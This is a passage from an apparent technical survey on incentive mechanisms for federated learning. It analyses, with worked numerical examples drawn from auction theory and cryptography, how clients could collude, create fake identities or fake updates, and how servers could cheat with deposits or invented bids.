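FRAD was designed for synchronous training, so these results don't show that pricing works better than detection in general. Pan and colleagues also assumed that clients upload more often when they gain more, so it isn't surprising that better rewards brought in more updates. They measured free riding as the gap between the fee and the estimated cost, and didn't count fake updates. The fee should discourage clients that only download the model, but the published algorithm has no step that tests each upload, so a client that uploads invented numbers could still collect the reward.

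### Checking the work before paying

The most direct defence is to test each update and pay only for those that pass. If client C loses both its pay and its deposit when it fails, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of catching it reaches

$$\frac{50}{60 + D}$$

where $D$ is the deposit. The test must catch 83% of fakes if there is no deposit, 63% if the deposit is 20 and 31% if it is 100, so a deposit can make up for a weak test, as in *OVIG*. But with a deposit of 100, wrongly rejecting one honest update in sixteen would wipe out an honest client's average gain. As *MURIM*'s results suggest, clients with unusual data are the most likely to suffer. And a client that passes may still have trained on only half the data it promised. Testing before payment leaves less room for cheating, but it doesn't restore the proof.

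In principle, a server could remove the incentive for clients to exaggerate their data by measuring exactly how much each client improves the model and paying a price per unit of improvement that doesn't depend on the client's claims. Each client's cost would then be the only private number. Real measurements are much rougher. They depend on the server's test data, so a clinic with scans of a rare disease may appear to contribute nothing if the test data contains no such scans.

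Measuring a client's contribution can also take a lot of computation. The Shapley value, a common way to share credit, averages what a client adds to every possible combination of the others. Wen and colleagues point out that the server has to value all of those combinations. Ten clients form 1,024 combinations, and twenty form more than a million. Faster methods compare clients' updates or test each client's model separately, but they may give too much credit to clients whose data duplicates someone else's.

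Both kinds of check work best when the server can see individual updates, which the cryptography described earlier is meant to hide. Clients therefore have to give up some privacy for the server to find out whether they did the work.

*FLMarket* avoids checks during training by setting prices beforehand. Clients know what they will earn before they spend anything, which 84.7% of people in the paper's survey said would make them more willing to take part. The server uses a cryptographic protocol to learn the overall mix of data without seeing any one client's mix, since even simple counts can reveal personal habits, sales records or financial status. Each client then calculates its own score and sends it to the server.

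The models trained by *FLMarket*'s chosen clients were over 10% more accurate than those from other methods that select clients before training. Compared with a method that evaluates clients during training, *FLMarket* was over 2% more accurate and three times as fast. But these gains depend on trusting clients. The protocol that protects clients' privacy also hides the figures the server would need to catch client 2 doubling its score, so even with pricing before training, the only guarantee is still the original proof about costs.

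Procaccia and colleagues suggest cryptographic proofs and auditable records to confirm that clients contribute what the server asked for. A proof could show that a client ran the agreed training on a particular set of records, but not that the records describe real patients. A consortium of hospitals could write audits into its contract and send someone to check a sample of the scans, but a server that pays thousands of phone users a few cents a round can't afford to do that.

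## Whether collusion, fake identities and a dishonest server can be stopped

The earlier reverse auction is truthful only if each client bids alone. Clients A, B, C, D and E have true costs of 20, 30, 50, 60 and 90, the server hires the three lowest bidders, and D's losing bid of 60 sets the price. Suppose D agrees with A, B and C to bid 89. A, B and C still win, but the server now pays each of them 89, or 267 in total rather than 180. If the four clients split the extra 87 equally, each winner passes 7.25 to D, and each of the four is 21.75 better off.

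A deposit does not prevent this, because the winners all finish training and get their money back. Their updates are genuine, so they pass any test of the work. Even D's bid looks normal, since a client with a true cost of 89 would have bid the same.

Economists call such a group a bidding ring. C could make the deal with D alone, and A and B would each gain 29 without knowing why. E's bid of 90 limits the price, but if E joined too, the only limit would be the most the server was willing to pay.

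### What holds a ring together

D has no reason to betray the ring by bidding low, because it would have to bid less than 50 to win and would then receive 50 for work that costs it 60. D's risk is that the winners keep its share.

Repeated auctions reduce that risk. If a winner refuses to pay, D can go back to bidding 60, which costs the winner 21.75 in every later auction. Paying D is worthwhile if there is at least a one-in-four chance of another auction after each one. A server that runs a new auction for every training round easily meets that condition.

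Publishing bids on a blockchain also helps the ring. The winners could put D's share into their own smart contract, which would pay D automatically once the public record showed a bid of 89. The ring could then hold together even in a one-time auction, because D would no longer have to trust the winners to pay.

The server has several ways to weaken a ring:

- It can set a reserve price, the most it will pay. A reserve of 70 would cut the ring's extra income from 87 to 30. But if the reserve is too low, the server can't fill its places, and it needs to know something about clients' costs to choose well.
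- It can attract more bidders. One honest client with a cost of 62 would cut the extra income to 6, unless the ring recruited it too. This should make rings much harder to organise among thousands of phones than among five hospitals.
- It can keep bids sealed. This helps less than it might seem, because a winner that receives 89 can tell that D kept its promise.
- It can pay winners their own bids. A, B and C would then have to ask for 89 themselves, and D could undercut them at 88 and gain 28, more than its share of the ring's income. However, clients would no longer bid their true costs.

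Bidders can still collude when winners are paid what they bid. *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats* (2021) describes a cartel of building firms in Okinawa, Japan, where the lowest acceptable bid won and the winner was paid that amount. The firms had few competitors and knew who they were, which made it easier to collude. After an investigation in 2005, the prefecture invited more firms to bid and stopped revealing their identities beforehand. A consortium of hospitals could hardly do either, since its members are few and already know one another.

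### Detecting and discouraging rings

Competition authorities can look for statistical signs of a ring in past bids. In Okinawa, one of the most useful measures was the coefficient of variation, which shows how spread out the bids are relative to their average. *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (2020) points out that such tests work less well when some bidders are honest, because their bids distort the pattern. In the five-client auction, only D changes its bid, and the coefficient rises only from 0.49 to 0.52, so a server would need records of many auctions to detect the ring.

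Another approach is to give some members of a colluding group a reason to cheat the others. *An Incentive Mechanism for Crowd Sensing with Colluding Agents* (2018) does this for people who collect data with their phones. If two of them agree to ask for the same price and the buyer needs only one, the mechanism always picks the same person, so the other never gets any work and has a reason to undercut the agreed price. But if the members can pay one another, they could compensate the person who loses out.

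*Is Collusion-Proof Procurement Expensive?* (2015) describes an auction for a single job in which bidders report both their costs and their ring, the group of bidders they collude with. The paper proves that no ring gains by lying about either. The buyer has to pay for honest reports, because a ring will reveal itself only if doing so is at least as profitable as staying hidden.

Under the same principle, the server in the five-client auction would ignore D's bid when calculating C's payment. If C and D declared themselves a ring, C would receive 90 and A and B would still receive 60 each. The total of 210 is less than the 267 the ring can get by lying but more than the honest total of 180. If A, B, C and D all declared themselves a ring, E would be the only outside bidder, and the reserve price would determine most of what the server paid.

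Joint bidding can also be part of the design. In *DualGFL* (2024), clients openly form coalitions around local servers, and the coalitions bid against one another to take part in training. This preserves competition only if there are enough coalitions.

No federated learning study appears to have tested an auction against clients that coordinate their bids. In *Privacy as Commodity*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a reverse auction in which clients sell some of their privacy. They assume that clients bid independently but acknowledge that a group could coordinate to inflate payments, a problem they leave to future work. Tang and Yu's tests of bidding floors included no colluding buyers.

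Other studies deal with collusion after the auction. *A correlation analysis-based federated learning framework for defending against collusion-free-riding attacks* (Xue, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) addresses clients that free ride together. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (2023) proposes penalties that depend on an average across clients. These should work against small groups, according to the paper, but a large enough group could shift the average and so reduce its own penalties.

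### One client with several names

A client can also cheat alone by entering false-name bids, which are bids under extra identities that it controls. Suppose client A bids its true cost of 20 and enters a second identity at zero. A's two identities and B now win, and C's losing bid sets the price at 50. A trains once, sends a copy of its update under the second name and receives 100. Training costs it 20, so its profit rises from 40 to 80.

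The server pays 150 for the work of two clients, and its average counts A's data twice and leaves out C's. A third identity would not help A, because B's bid of 30 would then set the price and A's profit would fall to 70.

Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, note that ordinary second-price auctions for one item generally resist fake identities, also called Sybils. An extra identity has nothing more to win when there is only one item. The five-client auction has three places, so a client with fake identities could win more than one, and copying an update for each identity takes no extra training.

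Fake identities are a worse problem if the server values combinations of clients. Yokoo and colleagues proved in 2004 that the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which pays each client according to what it adds, is vulnerable to them. They also proved that no auction for combinations of items can be both immune to fake identities and always efficient. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna cite a later result that, under some minor conditions, an immune auction for five items can guarantee no more than a third of the best possible value.

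The earlier example of two essential hospitals shows how a hospital could gain from a fake identity. The mechanism paid each of them 900 for scans that cost 100, although the model was worth only 1,000. A single hospital with both kinds of scan would receive 1,000 and make a profit of 800. If it registered as two hospitals, it would receive 900 twice and make a profit of 1,600.

Splitting a fixed reward equally among clients is just as risky. In Mazorra Roig and Della Penna's model, a client with $x$ identities gains

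$$\frac{x}{x+y}R - cx$$

where $R$ is the total reward, $y$ is the number of other identities and $c$ is the cost of creating each one. With a reward of 10, three other identities and a cost of 0.1, a client gains 2.4 with one identity and 3.8 with two. It would do best with 14, for a gain of about 6.8. If all four clients reason this way, each creates about 19 identities and gains only about 0.6.

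They prove that if identities are free to create, the server can remove this incentive only by paying out much less. The highest-paying rule in the class they study pays $n$ identities a total of $nR/2^{n-1}$. With a reward of $R = 10$, four clients share 5 and ten clients share about 0.20.

False names can also undermine a bidding ring. If the ring of A, B, C and D splits its extra 87 equally among everyone who registers, D could register under three names and take half of it. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna show that a ring of buyers in a second-price auction can prevent this by destroying part of its gains and still profit, so anonymity makes rings less profitable but doesn't eliminate them.

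### When a deposit for each identity helps

Requiring a deposit for every identity deters fake identities much less than charging a fee of the same size, because a client gets the deposits back if all its identities deliver updates. In the example above, a fee of 1.5 per identity would be enough to make a single identity the best choice.

The client loses what it could have earned with the money while the deposit is held, but that is usually little. Suppose client A can borrow at 20% a year and training takes a month. The deposit for the second identity would have to be 2,400 to cancel the extra profit of 40. Honest clients would have to put down the same amount for a job that pays 60.

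Onobhayedo and Oamen's minimum stake of $10 is cheap to hold for the same reason. At 4% interest, tying it up for a year costs 40 cents, which an identity earning 7 cents a round recovers in six rounds. The stake is a bigger obstacle for someone who wants thousands of identities and can't raise the money.

A deposit works much better if the server can detect fakes. If A's second identity loses its pay and its deposit $D$ when the server catches it, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches

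$$\frac{40}{50+D}$$

The server must catch 80% of fakes if there is no deposit, 57% if the deposit is 20 and 27% if it is 100.

A server that can see individual updates can easily detect exact copies. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) introduced FoolsGold, which gives clients less influence if their updates are too similar. The method was designed to counter sabotage. In the paper's test on images of digits, one malicious identity succeeded in 35.9% of attempts and two succeeded in 96.2%. A client that wants to be paid twice could avoid detection by using a different half of its data to train under each identity.

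Onobhayedo and Oamen would instead reward only model updates that go in a new direction, and score them for the whole group. Splitting one update among 100 identities leaves the group's score unchanged. But if the server divided the group's reward equally among identities, the client with the most identities would still get the largest share.

The most reliable protection is to check who the clients are. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested a system that accepts updates only from approved identities. The system rejected every fake client, and the model scored 0.873, compared with 0.874 without an attack, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Without the identity check, five fake clients that reversed their labels reduced the score by about 0.13 under ordinary averaging.

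The test shows that the system can enforce a list of approved clients, but somebody still has to decide who belongs on it. That is easy for a group of hospitals but hard for millions of phones. Approved clients can also misbehave. When the largest one reversed its labels, the model's score fell to 0.480 in one of three runs.

### A server that profits from dropouts

Deposits also give the server a way to cheat. Suppose client C has deposited 20 and is due 60 at the end of training. Just before C's final upload, the server blocks C's connection and reports that C has left. If the server keeps both the deposit and the unpaid 60, it gains 80 and loses only one update. C loses its deposit and nearly 50 in costs.

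The table compares rules for what happens to the money, assuming that A and B are the only other winners. It leaves out the value of C's last update.

| Rule if C is missing | Server's gain from cutting off C | Gain to A and B together |
|---|---|---|
| Server keeps the deposit and C's pay | 80 | 0 |
| Contract destroys the deposit, server keeps C's pay | 60 | 0 |
| A and B receive the deposit, server keeps C's pay | 60 | 20 |
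| Contract destroys the deposit and C's pay | 0 | 0 |
| A and B receive the deposit and C's pay | 0 | 80 |
| Contract destroys both, and server loses a deposit of 20 | −20 | 0 |

Destroying only the client's deposit therefore leaves the server with most of its incentive to force the client out. Delayed pay creates the same problem even without a deposit. A server that keeps the forfeited money gains more by forcing out a client that has more to lose.

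Destroying C's pay as well removes the server's incentive, but an honest server then pays for work it doesn't receive. If 8% of clients drop out by accident, the server loses an average of 4.80 for each client it hires at 60.

Giving the money to the other clients rewards them for attacking C's connection or falsely accusing C. *BlockFLA*'s penalty for wrong accusers helps only if someone can establish whether an accusation is true. The server could also enter a fake client and collect part of the money.

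*Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2024) uses payments between clients to discourage them from distorting their updates. Each client pays in proportion to how far the squared size of its update exceeds the average for the others, and receives money if its update is below that average. If the squared sizes are 4, 4 and 10, the third client might pay 6 and the other two receive 3 each. The server neither gains nor loses money, so it has no financial reason to cheat. But each client profits when another's update looks large, and a similar rule for dropouts would make each client profit when another drops out.

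A deposit from the server is the only option in the table that makes the server lose money for cutting off C. But if the server loses its deposit whenever a client is missing, it also pays for power cuts and for clients that choose to leave. A fairer rule would take the deposit only when the server was at fault, but somebody would have to prove that it was.

### Who caused the dropout?

Even if a smart contract detects that C's update is missing, it can't determine whether C never sent it, the network failed or the server ignored it.

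To protect itself, C could put a hash of its update on the blockchain before the deadline, but this would prove only that C had something ready on time, not that it gave the server the update. The server could send a signed receipt for each upload, but a dishonest server would refuse to sign. C could put the whole update on the blockchain, but 20 million parameters at four bytes each take up about 80 megabytes, far too much for most blockchains.

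A more practical solution is to send updates to several independent parties. Onobhayedo and Oamen's committee could have seven members, for example, and would work as long as no more than two were faulty. Its cryptographic proof also shows whether the committee followed the stated rules for dropouts. The proof can reveal that the committee mishandled updates it received, but not whether a missing update was ever sent. If C's own connection fails, the committee knows no more than a single server would.

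The design is also meant to stop whoever runs the training from changing the rules retroactively. Otherwise, a server could shorten its deadline in round 100 and apply the change to rounds 95 to 99, so that clients that had been on time would count as late. New rules take effect only after a waiting period, and each round's record identifies the rules in force at the time.

Organisations can also go to court, but phone owners can't realistically sue over a few cents and may never learn that others had the same experience.

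### Fake bids by the auctioneer

The server can also cheat in the auction. Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, call an auction credible if the auctioneer cannot profitably break the rules without a bidder noticing. A second-price auction is not credible. If the top two bids are $100 and $50, the auctioneer can charge the winner $99 and claim that another bidder offered that much. Akbarpour and Li quote a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted charging an elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the next bid was much lower.

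In the five-client auction, the server could invent a client that bid 51 and pay A, B and C 51 each, saving 27. If the winners don't compare payments, it could tell each one something different about the bids and pay them 21, 31 and 51, a total of 103 instead of 180. Clients that expected this would ask for more than their true costs, and the proof that they bid honestly would no longer apply. Quality scores make such cheating even harder to detect, because the server can blame a low payment on a rival's excellent data.

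Akbarpour and Li prove that an auction that maximises the seller's revenue can't have all three of the following properties if only winners pay:

- Each bidder bids only once, without seeing the other bids.
- Bidders have no reason to misstate their values.
- The auctioneer has no reason to break the rules.

Auctions like *FMore*, which pay winners their own bids, lack the second property, and auctions with critical payments lack the third. The remaining choice is an auction in which the price changes step by step. For federated learning, the server would start with a high price and lower it until only three clients remained. E would leave at 90 and D at 60, and the server would pay the others 60. The server could pretend that D was still bidding and keep lowering the price, but it would risk losing C at 50.

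Akbarpour and Li's proof covers sales of a single item, and their *Supplement to "Credible Auctions"* (2020) extends the idea to several items. A falling price keeps the server honest, but clients must stay connected throughout, a disadvantage for phones.

Paying winners their own bids may not keep the auctioneer honest either. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that when only the seller knows its cost, even the best first-price auction is no longer credible, although a rising-price auction can be. A server would usually be in a similar position, since it knows better than its clients what a model is worth to it.

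### Making fake bids expensive

*Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020) avoids this trade-off with cryptography and fines. Each bidder first sends the auctioneer a commitment, which fixes the bid without revealing it. The auctioneer forwards all the commitments to everyone, and the bidders then reveal their bids.

This prevents the auctioneer from inventing a bid after seeing the others, but the auctioneer can still commit to fake bids beforehand and reveal only the useful ones. Suppose the only real buyer values an item at 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the minimum price is 1. An honest auctioneer earns 1, while a dishonest one can earn 1.5 on average by committing to a fake bid of 2. It reveals the fake bid and charges 2 if the buyer bid 2, and otherwise conceals it and charges 1.

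Ferreira and Weinberg therefore fine anyone who fails to reveal a bid and give the money to the winner. With a fine of 1, concealing the fake bid leaves the seller with nothing, so its average income falls back to 1 and it gains nothing by cheating. In practice, bidders would have to deposit the fine beforehand, because nobody could collect it from a fake bidder later.

The fine needed depends on how common very high values are. If they become rare quickly enough, a fine equal to the best minimum price is enough for any number of bidders. In less favourable cases, the fine has to grow with the number of bidders and may still leave the auctioneer a small gain from cheating. In an extreme case, where the chance that a buyer's value exceeds $x$ is $1/x$, no fine works. An honest auctioneer earns 1, but one who submits ten well-chosen fake bids earns at least 9.8, because the fake bids are so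 high that the auctioneer hardly ever pays a fine.

A reverse auction should avoid that extreme, since the server's reserve price limits how much it can save. Ferreira and Weinberg prove that when values have an upper limit, a fine above that limit always works. By the same reasoning, a server that hires one client and never pays more than 100 could need a fine of just over 100. Every bidder, including those that lose, would have to deposit that much.

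Honest bidders also pay the fine if they lose their connection before revealing their bids. Ferreira and Weinberg considered restarting the auction or ignoring missing bids instead. But a restart would let the auctioneer use what it had learned, and ignoring missing bids makes the fake bids profitable. The risk of fining an honest participant is smaller than with deposits for training, because bidding takes much less time.

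### Encrypted bids

Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted numbers, so a server can score bids without clients sending their prices or data descriptions unencrypted. This can keep clients from learning about their rivals. But if the server has the key, it can still read every bid and invent new ones, so encryption alone doesn't make the auction credible.

Basic RSA allows encrypted numbers to be multiplied, but it always encrypts the same number to the same result. A rival that intercepts a client's encrypted number of processors can therefore encrypt every plausible number with the public key and see which one matches.

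Encryption also does little against bidding rings. *Formalization and verification of data auction mechanism* concludes that encrypting the essential information in a data auction prevents collusion. *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) describes a similar claim by Xiong and Xiong, who record buyers' and sellers' valuations on a blockchain so that nobody can alter them. Both methods can stop participants from reading or changing bids during the auction, but D can agree by phone beforehand to bid 89, and the blockchain would then store that false bid unaltered.

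Several parties could protect bids from the server as well by each holding part of the key, or by running the auction jointly without any of them seeing the bids. Sun and colleagues assume a trusted auctioneer and suggest using joint computation or secure hardware to provide one. Hospitals could share the key, as long as enough of them refused to help the server cheat. If decryption required every part, as in one version of *DeepChain*, a power cut at one hospital would stop the auction.
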